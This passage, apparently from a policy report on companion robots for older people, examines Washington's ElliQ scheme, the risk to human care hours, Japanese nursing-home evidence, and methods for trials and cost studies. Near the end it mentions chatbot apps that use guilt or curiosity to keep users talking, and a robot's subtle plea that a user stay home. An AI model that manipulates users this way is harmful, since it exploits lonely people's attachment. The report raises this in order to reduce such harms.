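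A device that helps Rosa with her medication might lower the amount of care she is officially assessed as needing, but one that only cheers her up won't. By classing ElliQ as help with daily tasks, Washington has made it free to people who could never have afforded it, but has also made it easier to use the device as a reason to reduce their care.

ElliQ may not do much of a carer's work. In the pilot that preceded the scheme, in Grays Harbor and Pacific counties, participants used it 60 times a day on average, according to Intuition Robotics. They also averaged 145 health-related activities and 130 wellness activities a year, which together make about three activities every four days, or roughly 1% of all interactions. The company may count pill reminders separately, but judging by these figures, users seem to have mostly chatted, played and asked questions.

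#### Does accepting the robot cost a client anything?

Washington's manuals and rates don't show what the state pays for ElliQ. DSHS tells case managers in Roads to Community Living to enter a rate and frequency when they order the robot, but the manual doesn't give the rate. The main list of rates for July 2025 has no entry under the robot's service code. The state may pay the retail price of $59 a month, a discounted price, or a higher one that includes extra services.

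It is also unclear whether a client who accepts ElliQ gives up money or hours that would otherwise go towards a carer. This could happen in at least three ways.

The robot could use up a client's allowance for equipment. Community First Choice gives each client $550 a year for assistive technology and training in daily skills, separately from personal care. At the retail price, ElliQ would exhaust this in the tenth month, leaving nothing for, say, a device that reads medicine labels aloud. The November 2025 manual also bans spending the allowance on anything with a monthly fee, apart from additions to an emergency alarm. The state must therefore have changed the rule or put ElliQ in a category of its own, in which case the robot may not count against the allowance. Washington State DSHS's *Policy 4.26 Assistive Technology* (2026), which covers clients with developmental disabilities, still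 requires special approval for items over $550 and doesn't mention the robot.

The state could also let clients exchange personal care hours for the robot. It already lets them use some of those hours for skills training. The manuals don't extend this to ElliQ, but the arrangement would be easy to copy.

The third possibility, a lower score at the next assessment, seems the most likely to go unnoticed. A case manager sets each client's hours using a detailed assessment, and the state's definition of personal care takes assistive devices into account. This is reasonable for a walking frame, since someone who walks well with one doesn't need a person to hold them up. But suppose Rosa lives in Washington and gets hours partly because she forgets her pills. If ElliQ's reminders stop her forgetting, the next assessor might record that she manages her medication, and her hours might fall.

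Cutting Rosa's hours would be correct by the state's logic, because she does need less help. She might still be worse off, since the carer who came about the pills was also the person she talked to on weekdays. If the robot broke down, she would need that help again the same day, but she might have to wait for a new assessment to get the hours back.

According to Fierce Healthcare, ElliQ's newer software continuously estimates how well users manage practical tasks such as shopping and cooking, and can alert clinicians when a user's condition seems to change. This could get someone more help sooner, but a state could also use the estimates as evidence that a client is coping. There is no sign that Washington uses them to set care hours.

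The scheme is voluntary. For clients with developmental disabilities, DSHS requires case managers to discuss privacy risks, such as video recording and stored personal data, and to explain that the client may refuse. Anyone who dislikes ElliQ can return it free. But to weigh the choice properly, Rosa needs to know whether saying yes will affect her hours, and she wouldn't find that in the published rules.

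### When the alternative is nobody

Defenders of robots reply that many people have no carer for a robot to replace. Every state offers Medicaid home care through optional programmes, according to *Medicaid Home Care (HCBS) in 2026* (2026) from KFF, an American health policy research organisation. Many of these programmes can limit how many people they accept, and the rest wait. A 2024 KFF survey counted just over 710,000 people on waiting lists, though most had intellectual or developmental disabilities rather than the ailments of old age, and some states list people without checking that they qualify. Even so, a great many people who need help at home don't have it, and giving one of them a robot doesn't take a carer away from them.

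Money for care doesn't guarantee a carer, because states widely report shortages of home care workers. Low pay helps explain the shortages. According to federal statistics, the median pay of home health and personal care aides was about $17 an hour in 2024, for work that is physically hard and often part-time. The shortage is therefore partly a result of what governments choose to pay. If a state pays too little to attract carers and then offers robots because it can't find any, the client would otherwise have had nobody, but the state is partly responsible for that. The robots may also reduce the pressure to raise wages, which would prolong the shortage.

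The defenders' reply fits Washington poorly. Medicaid Planning Assistance's *In-Home Care & Support from Washington Medicaid (Apple Health) Community First Choice* explains that Community First Choice is an entitlement, so anyone who qualifies gets help without a waiting list. The people to whom the state is offering ElliQ are, by definition, people to whom it already owes human care. They can choose a friend or certain relatives as their paid carer, although not their husband or wife. If Rosa's niece lives nearby, the alternative to a robot is care from her niece rather than being left alone, and that care costs the state $37.56 an hour.

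But a right to hours of care doesn't guarantee that a carer turns up. Clients who choose their own carer must find a substitute when that person is ill. Under the manual, clients who want personal care but currently have nobody providing it can have an emergency alarm in the meantime. Someone in that position would plausibly be better off with ElliQ than without it.

The state has also been rationing help in other programmes. Washington State DSHS's *2025 HCS Management Bulletins* (2025) lists a November 2025 notice about a waiting list and spending reductions in Medicaid Alternative Care and Tailored Supports for Older Adults. Both help people who live at home and the relatives who look after them unpaid. The average benefit was up to $844 a month, enough for 14 ElliQ subscriptions at the retail price. Four months after the notice, it was announced that ElliQ would be available without a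 cap in Community First Choice.

These are separate programmes, and nothing suggests that the cuts paid for the robots. The timing still roughly fits the two-tier argument. The state limits support that consists mostly of people's time because it is expensive, while a robot is cheap enough to offer to everyone who qualifies.

#### Better than nothing, and then instead of something

As with the British befrienders, the defenders' reply can stop being true over time. Suppose Rosa lives in a state with a waiting list and gets a robot while she waits. She takes her pills, eats regularly and tells anyone who asks that she is managing. When a place opens the following year, it goes to someone on the list who seems to be coping less well.

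This might be the right decision, because the other person's need may be greater. But Rosa would have been better off on the day she got the robot and possibly worse off a year later, and the defenders' reply covers only the initial benefit.

One could object that two tiers of care are acceptable if the lower one is better than what people had before. Few people call it unjust that some take taxis and others take the bus. If robots became good enough, well-off people might choose them too, and having one would no longer be a sign of low income. Some well-off people already buy expensive robots for fun.

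The comparison with buses works only if a robot provides the same thing as a human carer. It may well do so for pill reminders. Sparrow and Danaher disagree about whether a machine can provide real company, and most people seem to act as though it can't. A rich widower may buy a robot, for example, but he is unlikely to dismiss his carer because of it. The lower tier would consist of people who have a robot but no carer, so any injustice would lie in the lack of a carer.

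It also matters who decides. If the state offered Rosa either a robot or an extra 19 minutes a week with her carer, and she took the robot, it would be hard to say that anyone had wronged her. She may like ElliQ, and 19 minutes isn't much. If the state chose the robot for her without asking, she could fairly complain that people with savings get to make this choice for themselves.

### What robots have done to care work in Japan

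Nobody seems to have measured how companion robots in private homes affect carers' jobs or hours. The best evidence on robots and care work comes from Japanese nursing homes, and it doesn't show robots replacing staff.

Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, studied how robots affected staffing in care homes across the country. Comparing homes with and without robots would mislead, because a well-run home with money to spare may both buy robots and hire more people. They therefore used differences in how generously prefectures subsidised robots. A generous subsidy gives a home a reason to buy a robot but shouldn't otherwise affect how many carers it employs, so staffing differences that follow the subsidies are probably due to the robots.

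Care homes that adopted robots ended up with more staff and found it easier to keep staff. The additional workers were care workers and nurses on flexible rather than regular contracts. Regular nurses' monthly wages fell, which the researchers think reflects a lighter workload. A less favorable interpretation is that robots helped homes rely more on casual staff.

The same three economists later followed nursing homes over time in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*. Adopting robots was again associated with more staff and better retention, particularly among workers on non-regular contracts and in homes that used monitoring robots, which track residents in bed. Carers shifted their effort towards work that needs a human touch. Homes also used fewer physical restraints and had fewer residents with pressure sores. Homes may have made other improvements when they bought robots, so the robots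 may not account for all of these changes.

In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright reaches a gloomier conclusion from watching staff use robots in a nursing home. The home tried a lifting machine called Hug, a robotic seal called PARO and a humanoid robot called Pepper, and each made more work for staff. They had to fetch Hug from storage, wheel it from room to room and put it away, and many preferred to lift residents themselves, partly because it gave them a moment of contact. When Pepper led exercise sessions, a carer had to stand beside it and copy the movements so that residents would follow.

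PARO added to the staff's work because they had to manage residents' relationships with it. One resident kept trying to take off its fur, and another became so attached that she wouldn't eat or go to bed without it.

Wright's account and the economists' findings may be compatible. A home may need more staff to move, clean and supervise its robots, which would appear in the data as robots increasing employment. But extra work alone wouldn't explain why staff stayed longer or why fewer residents had pressure sores. More likely, some robots help, such as bed sensors that work silently all night, while others are a nuisance, such as Pepper, which needs an assistant.

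### Why these results tell us little about robots at home

Japan's experience does not show that people with companion robots will keep their carers. The machines that did best there track residents in bed, which makes carers more effective without replacing them. A sensor alerts a night nurse when a resident gets up, but the nurse still has to go and help. ElliQ, by contrast, mainly talks to people and reminds them of things, which a carer would otherwise do in person.

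Nursing homes also have a minimum number of staff. Japan generally requires one nurse or carer for every three residents, so a manager who bought ten robots couldn't have dismissed half the staff. People cared for at home have no such protection, because the state decides how many hours of care they get and no rule sets a minimum number of people they must see in a week. Japan has begun to loosen its rule. Since 2024 it has let some private care homes that use monitoring technology operate with 10% fewer staff if they can show that care doesn't suffer. The government had to decide that technology could count towards staffing, and Washington might one day decide that it counts towards hours of home care.

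Companion robots' monitoring functions are closer to what the economists studied. Hyodol sends an alert when its user hasn't moved, and ElliQ can flag a change in someone's condition. But while the person who gets the alert in a nursing home is down the corridor, at home it may be a welfare officer across town with hundreds of other clients, or a son at work. If nobody has time to respond, better monitoring records more about a person who is alone without getting them any help.

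Wright's findings may carry over better, because machines need looking after wherever they are. In a nursing home, paid staff do this work, and researchers can observe it. At home, Rosa's son would have to reconnect the robot when the Wi-Fi changes, correct the pill schedule and reassure his mother when it says something odd. He might do this cheerfully, and visit more often as a result. But if the state cut her carer's hours because of the robot, he would be doing some of the carer's work unpaid, and the saving would look larger in the state's accounts than it was.

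## How could these effects be measured?

Researchers already have tools for measuring most of the feared harms, but few robot studies have used them. A loneliness questionnaire takes a few minutes, while counting visits or following people after the robot is gone takes months. Some harms also require larger studies to detect than others, and most robot studies have been too small to detect anything but a large effect.

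### Loneliness

The 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale is still a sensible main measure. Of the 19 studies that Mehrabi and Ghezelbash pooled, 16 used a version of it, so a new trial that did the same would be easy to compare with them.

A loneliness scale can't show much improvement in people who aren't lonely. Rebola and Malle (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of Older Adults' Acceptance of Robot Companions*, gave 19 people in independent and assisted living a Joy for All pet and surveyed them three times over six months. The participants reported little loneliness at the start, and it did not fall. We can learn almost nothing about the pet from this result, because they had little room to improve. Recruiting only lonely people solves this problem but increases regression to the mean, which makes a control group even more necessary.

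A single measurement at the end can also mislead. In the *five-case series of 18-month home use*, a 90-year-old woman scored 45 just before she got her RoBoHoN, then 29, 30, 22 and 33 at later visits. A study that stopped at 13 months would have reported a fall of 23 points, and one that stopped at 18 months a fall of 12. Monthly scores would give a fairer picture. Researchers should also record illnesses, bereavements and moves, since another woman became more depressed during the study, which her clinicians attributed to her worsening kidney disease.

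How many people a trial needs depends on the size of the effect it is looking for:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD ÷ difference)²

SD is the standard deviation of the scores, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With an SD of 10, a trial needs about 32 people per group to detect the 7-point difference that Murayama and Takase planned for. It needs about 163 per group to detect the 3.1-point difference they found, because halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

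Their trial still got a significant result with 34 people per group, partly because it compared changes in each person's score. These changes varied less than the scores did, with a standard deviation of about 5.6, which gives about 50 per group in the formula. But people's loneliness probably drifts more over a year than over four weeks, so a long trial would lose much of this advantage, and 163 per group is a safer target.

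### Contact with other people

The Tokyo trial measured contact with four questions. Participants reported how often they met friends or neighbours and how often they talked to them by phone, email or fax, and they answered the same two questions about relatives. The researchers converted the answers into a monthly total, which was about 37 contacts in both groups at the start.

The robot's estimated effect was 0.1 extra contacts a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 7.6 fewer to 7.8 more. The trial therefore can't rule out that the robot reduced people's contacts by a fifth. Given the variation in the trial, detecting a loss of one contact a week would take about 250 people per group, more than are needed for the loneliness result.

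Answers to these questions would change if the son of Rosa, the 83-year-old from earlier examples, began ringing only on Sundays instead of every evening, but not if he still rang every evening and hung up after two minutes. Three calls a day would also get the same answer as one, because the top option is "6-7 times a week", and the questions leave out paid carers. Phone records and a short diary kept by the people who usually visit would fill some of these gaps.

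The six-item Lubben Social Network Scale measures how many relatives and friends a person hears from at least once a month, can talk to about private matters and could call on for help. Scores run from 0 to 30, and a score below 12 suggests a risk of isolation. The scale would show whether Rosa still has people she can turn to, but scores change slowly, so a trial should also count contacts.

Researchers could also analyse people's conversations with the robot. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) provides definitions for coding conversations with AI companions, though not with robots. It defines displacement as redirecting feelings or behaviour from their original target to someone or something else, such as the companion, and isolation as a distancing from one's relationships that the interaction causes or intensifies. A coder could use these definitions to flag a conversation in which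 someone mentions skipping bingo to stay in and chat, but would miss a user who simply stops mentioning her friends. Reading private conversations is also intrusive, which is why Murayama and Takase chose not to analyse the conversations in their study.

### Emotional dependence

No questionnaire seems to exist for dependence on a companion robot, so researchers might borrow one made for chatbots. Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) developed the LLM-D12 with 526 British users of language models. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Six cover instrumental dependency, which is reliance on the software for decisions and tasks, and six cover relationship dependency, which is treating it as a companion.

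*Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues, 2026) lists the scale's items in full, and their wording fits robots badly. One of the relationship items is "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone", and another says that it adds to the user's social life. A robot that did exactly what its makers hope would therefore raise its user's dependency score. If Rosa went from strongly disagreeing with both items to strongly agreeing, her relationship score would rise by 10 points out of a possible 30, although nothing bad had happened to her.

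The relationship items also don't cover how the user feels when the companion is unavailable, which is central to emotional dependence. The instrumental items are mostly about making decisions, so they wouldn't show whether Rosa has stopped checking her pillbox. Yankouskaya and colleagues say that dependency in their sense need not mean that anything is wrong. The 387 people in the Turkish study were 25 years old on average, so researchers would have to check that the questions work for people in their eighties.

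Other questionnaires come closer to measuring dependence. Yankouskaya and colleagues describe the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which adapts the criteria for gaming disorder and covers withdrawal, loss of control and conflict. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) developed a scale with items on sadness and anxiety about losing the connection with an AI, and on guilt about neglecting it. The Lexington Attachment to Pets Scale might be a better model for a robotic cat, though its items on animal rights would have to be removed. *The Dog–Owner Relationship* describes the scale's 23 items, some of which measure how much a pet substitutes for people.

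Most questions about dependence ask people to predict how upset they would be without the robot, and they may predict badly. A direct test is to see what happens when the robot fails. Researchers could log every Wi-Fi or server outage, ring the user the next day, and ask how she slept, whether she was upset and whether she called anyone. Deliberate outages would be more informative, but they could upset people who depend on the robot for comfort and leave others without their pill reminders.

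*What Are We Measuring?* (Khan, 2026) argues that researchers confuse bonds with trust, often using trust questionnaires to judge how close someone is to a robot. Some residents are distressed when PARO, the robotic seal, is taken away, but a trust questionnaire would have little to measure because nobody needs to trust PARO to do anything. Khan proposes measuring bonds through physical responses, such as whether stress falls when the robot is near, and measuring trust separately. He calls a strong bond with low trust "dependence" and a strong bond with high trust "symbiosis", which he considers ideal.

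He is right that trust and bonds are different, but his labels would mislead anyone looking for harm. Families who kept the reading robot Luka after their children had outgrown it count as dependent under his scheme, although he accepts that their case is benign. If Rosa adored a robot that worked perfectly, and she stopped returning her friends' calls, she would be in symbiosis. Measures of bonds and trust don't show whether someone's other relationships have suffered, so researchers would still have to measure those relationships.

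### Functional dependence

Functional dependence is easier to test because researchers can watch people do the task. Before the robot arrives, a researcher could ask Rosa to fill a week's pillbox and list tomorrow's appointments without help, then repeat the test a year later with the robot switched off. Pill bottles that record each opening could show how many doses she misses during an outage.

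The control group matters here too, since many people in their eighties lose some of these skills anyway. If robot users managing unaided go from taking 90% of their doses to 75%, while the control group goes from 90% to 80%, the robot accounts for 5 of the 15 percentage points lost.

Asking people whether they trust a companion robot's reminders would be a poor substitute for observing whether they follow them. In an experiment that Khan cites, a robot led 26 people through a staged emergency. Half of them had just watched the same robot do its job poorly, yet every one of them went where it led.

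### Rare harms

Most users may never become seriously dependent, which makes the harm hard to find in a small trial. Suppose the Tokyo researchers had checked all 34 people who had the robot and found no case of serious dependence. A handy approximation called the rule of three gives the highest rate that would still be compatible with this result, at 95% confidence:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of people checked = 3 ÷ 34 ≈ 8.8%

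If a harm affects a share p of users, the chance that a study of 34 users includes no cases is (1 − p)³⁴, which falls to about 5% when p is a little under 9%. Even if one user in 20 became seriously dependent, a study of that size would include no cases about 17% of the time.

To show that a harm affects fewer than 1% of users, researchers would have to check about 300 users and find no cases. Among the 14,500 or so users of the South Korean Hyodol doll, 1% would be 145 people. Public programmes are a better place than trials to look for rare harms because they have far more users, but they would have to reach people who have given their robot back and those who don't answer the phone.

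### Hours of human care

To find out whether robots replace carers, researchers need to know how many hours of help each person was entitled to, how many hours carers delivered, and how many hours of unpaid help relatives gave. The first two should be in the records of whoever pays for the care, so researchers could get them even for people who had dropped out of the study. Relatives would have to record their hours in a diary, including any time they spend fixing the robot.

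A trial that randomly assigns robots to individuals could still miss cuts to care hours that the robots cause. Assessors may avoid cutting anyone's hours while researchers are watching. Or the agency might decide that robots make cuts tolerable and take half an hour a week from everyone, including the control group, so the trial would find no difference between the groups. Comparing whole counties would help with the second problem. If a state introduced robots in randomly chosen counties a year before the others, researchers could see whether care hours fell earlier in those counties.

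### Who gets a robot, and who benefits

The concentration index summarises in one number whether something is concentrated among richer or poorer people:

C = 2 × cov(h, r) ÷ mean(h)

Here h is the amount each person has of whatever is being shared out, such as robots, and r is their income rank, from 0 for the poorest to 1 for the richest. The covariance, cov(h, r), is found by multiplying each person's difference from the mean of h by their difference from the mean of r, then averaging the results. It is positive when richer people tend to have more. The index runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no overall tilt toward rich or poor.

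Suppose a survey found these rates of robot ownership, which are invented:

| Income fifth | Poorest | Second | Third | Fourth | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own a robot | 2% | 3% | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| Average rank | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Mean ownership is 6% and the mean rank is 0.5. Multiplying each group's distances from these two means gives 1.6, 0.6, 0, 0.4 and 2.4. These products average 1.0, so the concentration index is C = 2 × 1.0 ÷ 6 = 0.33, which means ownership is clearly higher among the rich.

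Now suppose a city gives robots to another 10% of the poorest fifth, raising their rate to 12%. The index drops to 0.05, close to perfect equality, even though only 3% of the second fifth have robots, a quarter of the rate at either end of the income range. Because the index doesn't show this gap, which affects people like the retired school secretary, researchers should also publish the rate for each fifth.

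Researchers can use the same formula to detect two-tier care by applying it to both robots and hours of human care. A negative index for robots and a positive one for human hours would be a warning sign. Researchers would first have to adjust for how much help people need, since poorer people tend to be in worse health and should get more hours.

Rich and poor people may also benefit unequally from robots, even if they own them at equal rates. In their later analysis of the Tokyo data, Murayama and Takase estimated that loneliness fell by 1.35 points less for each step towards poorer self-rated finances, but the interval ran from 0.5 points more to 3.2 points less. Six of the 68 participants described their finances as limited or somewhat limited, and only one of them was in the control group, so the trial can't show whether the robot works as well for poor people as for others.

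To detect that a robot helps one half of the participants 3.1 points more than the other half, a trial needs roughly 650 people per group. That is about four times as many as it needs to detect an average effect of 3.1 points.

### A trial that could settle the main disputes

Researchers have mostly compared robots with no treatment. *Digital bridges to social connection* found four controlled studies of robots and loneliness, not all of them in older people, and all four used untreated comparison groups. Robotic pets had a significant effect, but conversational robots did not. These studies can't separate the effect of the robot from that of the attention that comes with it, or show whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

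A better trial would have three groups. One would get a talking robot, one would get the same robot in a quiet mode that answers requests but doesn't chat, and one would get a weekly phone call from a person. Comparing the first two groups would show whether conversation matters, and including the third would show how a robot compares with a modest amount of human company.

A registered trial already includes parts of this design. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Well-being (RoSEW)*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes a Shanghai medical school's plan to test LOVOT, a cuddly robot on wheels, with 60 care-home residents. Residents will get an active LOVOT that approaches people, a LOVOT that sits still and responds mainly to touch, or staff-led activities such as board games. Sessions will last 20 to 30 minutes, five days a week, for a month. Epistemonikos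 lists a second registration with the same comparison, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life (RoSELL)* (2025).

With 20 people per group and a standard deviation of 10, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, although the weekly questionnaires should let it detect smaller ones. A trial can also compare the robot with a person. Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023) randomised patients with dementia or delirium to two one-hour sessions with either the robot seal or a research assistant in *PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults*.

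The trial should take place in people's own homes and last at least a year, so that the novelty has time to wear off. Of the 34 randomised trials that Kim and Jeon reviewed, only two took place in the community or at home, and nine consisted of a single session. Researchers would then follow people after the robot has gone:

| When | What researchers record |
|---|---|
| Two or three times before the robot arrives | Loneliness, contacts, care hours, income, pillbox test |
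| Every month | Loneliness, contacts, outages, illnesses and bereavements |
| After a year | Dependence questions, pillbox test with the robot off, care hours |
| One week and one, three and six months after the robot leaves | Loneliness, distress, contacts, missed doses, care hours |

To measure the harm of withdrawal, researchers could collect half of the robots, chosen at random, after 12 months and the rest after 15, telling everyone their date at the start. For three months they could compare people who had lost their robot with people who still had one. This is ethically uncomfortable, but programmes already end, usually without anyone checking on the users afterwards. People who relied on the robot to remind them to take their pills should get another kind of reminder, and anyone who was badly distressed should get the robot back. Participants who bought their own robot would have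 to stay in the analysis.

Trials also need to follow up people who drop out. Suppose that 80% of users become 4 points less lonely, while the other 20% send the robot back and become 3 points lonelier. The average improvement is 2.6 points, but a trial that measured only those who stayed would report 4. Kim and Jeon had concerns about missing data in 18 of the 34 trials they reviewed and rated none at low risk of bias overall. Good follow-up is possible, at least in institutions. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, retained 386 of 415 Australian nursing-home residents five weeks after their last session with PARO or a toy, and most of the other 29 had died.

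The main obstacle is sample size. If a weekly phone call had about half the benefit of a robot, the difference would be only about 1.5 points, and detecting it would take around 700 people per group. A trial with three groups would need about 2,100 people, nearly three times the number of ElliQs that New York has placed. Adjusting for people's starting scores would somewhat reduce the number of people needed.

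Public programmes could make a randomised trial affordable. If an agency with more applicants than robots chose by lottery among those it had judged suitable, the people still waiting would form a control group at almost no extra cost.

### What the PARO cost study found

Cost-effectiveness studies ask how much benefit each extra dollar buys. The best-known one on companion robots used the Australian PARO trial, which ran in 2014 and 2015. Mervin and colleagues (2018), in *The cost effectiveness of using PARO, a therapeutic robotic seal*, calculated what each option cost above usual care, then divided this by the reduction in agitation on a 14-item questionnaire that staff filled in:

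| | Extra cost per resident | Cost per point of agitation avoided |
|---|---|---|
| PARO, 15 minutes three times a week | $50.47 | $13.01 |
| PARO with its robotic features disabled | $37.26 | $12.85 |

They concluded that the plush toy was slightly better value than the robot, and that both cost much less per point than group activities or sensory therapies.

But agitation on this questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups, so the costs per point are based on a benefit that may not exist. These costs correspond to reductions of about 3.9 points for PARO and 2.9 for the toy. After adjusting the scores, Moyle and colleagues put the reductions at 1.9 and 0.9 points. With those figures, PARO would cost about $27 a point and the toy about $41, which reverses the ranking. The interval for PARO ran from 5.8 points less agitation to 2.0 points more, so either ranking could be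 due to chance.

The result also depended on the measure. When research assistants coded videos of the residents, PARO did reduce agitation compared with usual care. Researchers should therefore name their main measure before they start, so that nobody can later pick whichever one gives the better result.

The study is mainly of historical interest for people living at home. The extra cost was low partly because residents shared the seals, whereas a robot in someone's flat has one user. A year of ElliQ costs about $720, which would also pay for a 25-minute call each week at the median American price of home care. If each lowered loneliness scores by 3 points, both would cost $240 a point, and the trial with a phone-call group would show which lowers them more. The researchers would have to include the cost of assessing and supporting users. If an agency saved money by cutting a carer's visits,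 they should report the lost visits next to the saving. Otherwise the robot would look cheap because it had replaced a carer's visits, which is what its critics object to.

### Weighing gains by who receives them

An ordinary cost-effectiveness study counts a one-point drop in loneliness the same for everyone. Someone who thinks gains matter more when they go to people with less can weight those gains more heavily.

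Suppose two plans cost the same. A discount on subscriptions would reach 100 people, mostly on middle incomes, and reduce their loneliness by 3 points each, or 300 in total. Free robots for 100 people on low incomes would reduce their loneliness by 2.5 points each, perhaps because their internet connections fail more often, or 250 in total. The discount is better if every point counts equally. If a point for someone on a low income counts 1.2 times as much, the plans are equally good, so anyone who gives those points more weight than that should prefer the free robots.

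There is no correct weight for benefits that go to people on low incomes, but calculating the weight at which the funding decision would change lets people see what they disagree about. If a robot hardly works, no weight will make it worth funding. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, already weights health gains, multiplying them by 1.2 or 1.7 when a condition is severe. An agency could weight by loneliness instead of income, which seems more sensible if the aim is to relieve loneliness, since some people on low incomes have plenty of company.

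### Reporting and funding

Even good measurements are of little use if researchers don't report them properly. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash had to fill in up to 24% of the standard deviations in their meta-analysis with estimates. For four of the 19 studies, they could not say how long the robot stayed. *Methodologies Used to Study the Feasibility, Usability, Efficacy, and Effectiveness* reviewed 33 studies of social robots for older people and found that 12 did not report who was eligible and 12 did not clearly describe their design.

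Mehrabi and Ghezelbash propose a Checklist for Assessing Robot Effectiveness (CARE). Under it, researchers would report participants' age, gender, social background, living arrangements and cognitive status. They would also describe the robot, how people used it, the control condition and the measurement tools, and give full results, including how many people kept using the robot and how many dropped out. The checklist could usefully add contact with other people, hours of care and what happened after the robot left.

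*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) also recommends more general standards, including SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI for trials of AI systems and TIDieR for describing an intervention so that others can repeat it. If a robot uses a language model, researchers should say which version people had and whether it changed, because a company could update the software during a trial.

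Public bodies and foundations have paid for much of the research. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council funded the PARO trial and its cost study, and Germany's research ministry funded the interviews by Du and colleagues about robotic pets. Foundations and a university partnership paid for *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), a German study of a commercial robot called Navel. The study's data are available only on request, to protect participants' privacy. By contrast, a survey run mainly by its maker is among the most favorable evidence for ElliQ.

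Companies can influence a study without paying for it. Staff of one of the firms behind BOCCO emo handed out the questionnaires in Tokyo, and makers often control the records of how people use their robots. In the RoBoHoN series, researchers lost access to these records when they switched to the commercial model, so the last ten months of the study have no log of how much the women talked to the robot.

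Registering a trial in advance makes it harder to hide a disappointing result. Murayama and Takase registered theirs and disclosed that they added the question about laughter later. Kim and Jeon found little sign that researchers had reported only favourable outcomes in the 34 published trials, so unpublished trials are the bigger worry. Before a public agency buys hundreds of robots, it could require the maker to give usage logs to independent researchers and let them publish whatever they find.

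## What would reduce the risks?

Most of the feared harms have plausible remedies, but hardly anyone has tested them on companion robots in people's homes. Makers could change how the robots behave, agencies could attach conditions when they give robots away, and lawmakers could regulate both. Laws on AI companions are now in force in the European Union, China, California and New York, and they probably cover most talking robots. These laws mainly concern how a machine deals with its user, and do little about who can get a robot or whether someone who accepts one loses their carer.

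### How the robot behaves

A robot could work against displacement by encouraging its user to contact other people. Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, has a policy of encouraging this. Shi and colleagues want AI systems to prompt people from time to time to share the worries they tell the AI with a friend, a relative or a mental health professional too. They haven't tested the idea, and no robot trial seems to have done so either. How the robot makes the suggestion probably matters. "Why not call someone?" is easy to ignore, and hurtful if there is nobody to call. Rosa, the 83-year-old from earlier examples, would get more out of a robot that offers to ring her friend Maria, places the call and then keeps quiet.

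Prompting Rosa won't help much if her son contacts her less because the robot's messages reassure him. The maker could add a reason to call to those messages, such as the news that she won at trivia and wants to tell him about it. To test this, a company could randomly assign half its families to get the plain message and half to get the one with a reason to call, then compare how often each group phones over three months. The test would cost very little, since only the wording changes.

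Limiting how often a robot speaks first might reduce emotional dependence and would annoy people less. Intuition Robotics already limits how often ElliQ approaches its user each day, but the company chooses the number itself. A low limit for everyone would be a mistake, because withdrawn people may never start a conversation and may value the robot's greeting more than others do. The robot could instead approach its user often in the first weeks and less often once she starts more conversations herself. If she goes silent, somebody should phone her, since she may be ill. Reminders about medicine would not count towards the limit. Nobody seems to have tried tapering a robot's approaches in this way.

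Robots should also let users end a conversation, unlike the chatbot apps that use guilt or curiosity to keep them talking. A robot needs a stricter rule than an app because it is still in the room after the conversation ends. Suppose Rosa says she is going out and the robot wishes her a nice afternoon, but then remarks, as she looks for her keys, that the flat will be very quiet. That remark is still a plea to stay. A maker could program the robot to stay silent for ten minutes after a goodbye, except for alarms and medicine reminders. Nobody knows whether removing such pleas makes people less dependent over months.

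Reminders that the robot is a machine are meant to prevent deception, and some people hope they will also prevent dependence. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) expect users who know they are talking to a machine to be much less likely to become dependent. They offer no evidence, and the care-home resident who loved PARO while knowing it was inanimate suggests otherwise. Users may also stop noticing a reminder they hear every morning. Someone with dementia might forget it within the hour, or find it upsetting each time.

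A reminder would be more useful if it told users something they don't already know. Most people can see that ElliQ is a machine. The woman in Osaka misunderstood something more important. She believed that her RoBoHoN would never repeat what she said, and the reminder "I send what you tell me to a company" would have corrected her.

Shi and colleagues propose two other notices. The first, given when people start using a system, would warn them that emotional support from AI may gradually change whom they want to confide in. The second would tell them when a practical conversation had turned emotional. This could be clumsy on a robot. If Rosa mentioned that her husband used to lay out her pills, the robot might reply that the conversation had become emotional. A small symbol on the screen would be kinder, though she might not notice it.

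Makers could protect people from suddenly losing a robot's help by building robots whose basic functions don't depend on the company's servers. A pill reminder needs little more than a clock. Conversation is harder, though a program on the family's own computer could take over some of Moxie's functions, and the reading robot Luka kept working after its maker stopped supporting it. Nobody seems to have run a trial of such designs. The robot would need better hardware, and nobody would fix security flaws in a device with a camera once its maker had gone. An abandoned robot should therefore be able to work with its internet connection switched off.

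### Conditions on free robots

An agency that buys hundreds of robots can set conditions that a single customer can't. No programme seems to have tested the conditions below, so the case for them rests on reasoning about how the harms would arise.

#### Protecting human care

The most direct protection against two-tier care is a rule that having a robot may not reduce the hours of human care someone is assessed as needing. Under the simplest version, the assessor would score Rosa as if she had no robot. If she had a daily 15-minute visit about her pills, she would keep it even if the robot's reminders worked perfectly.

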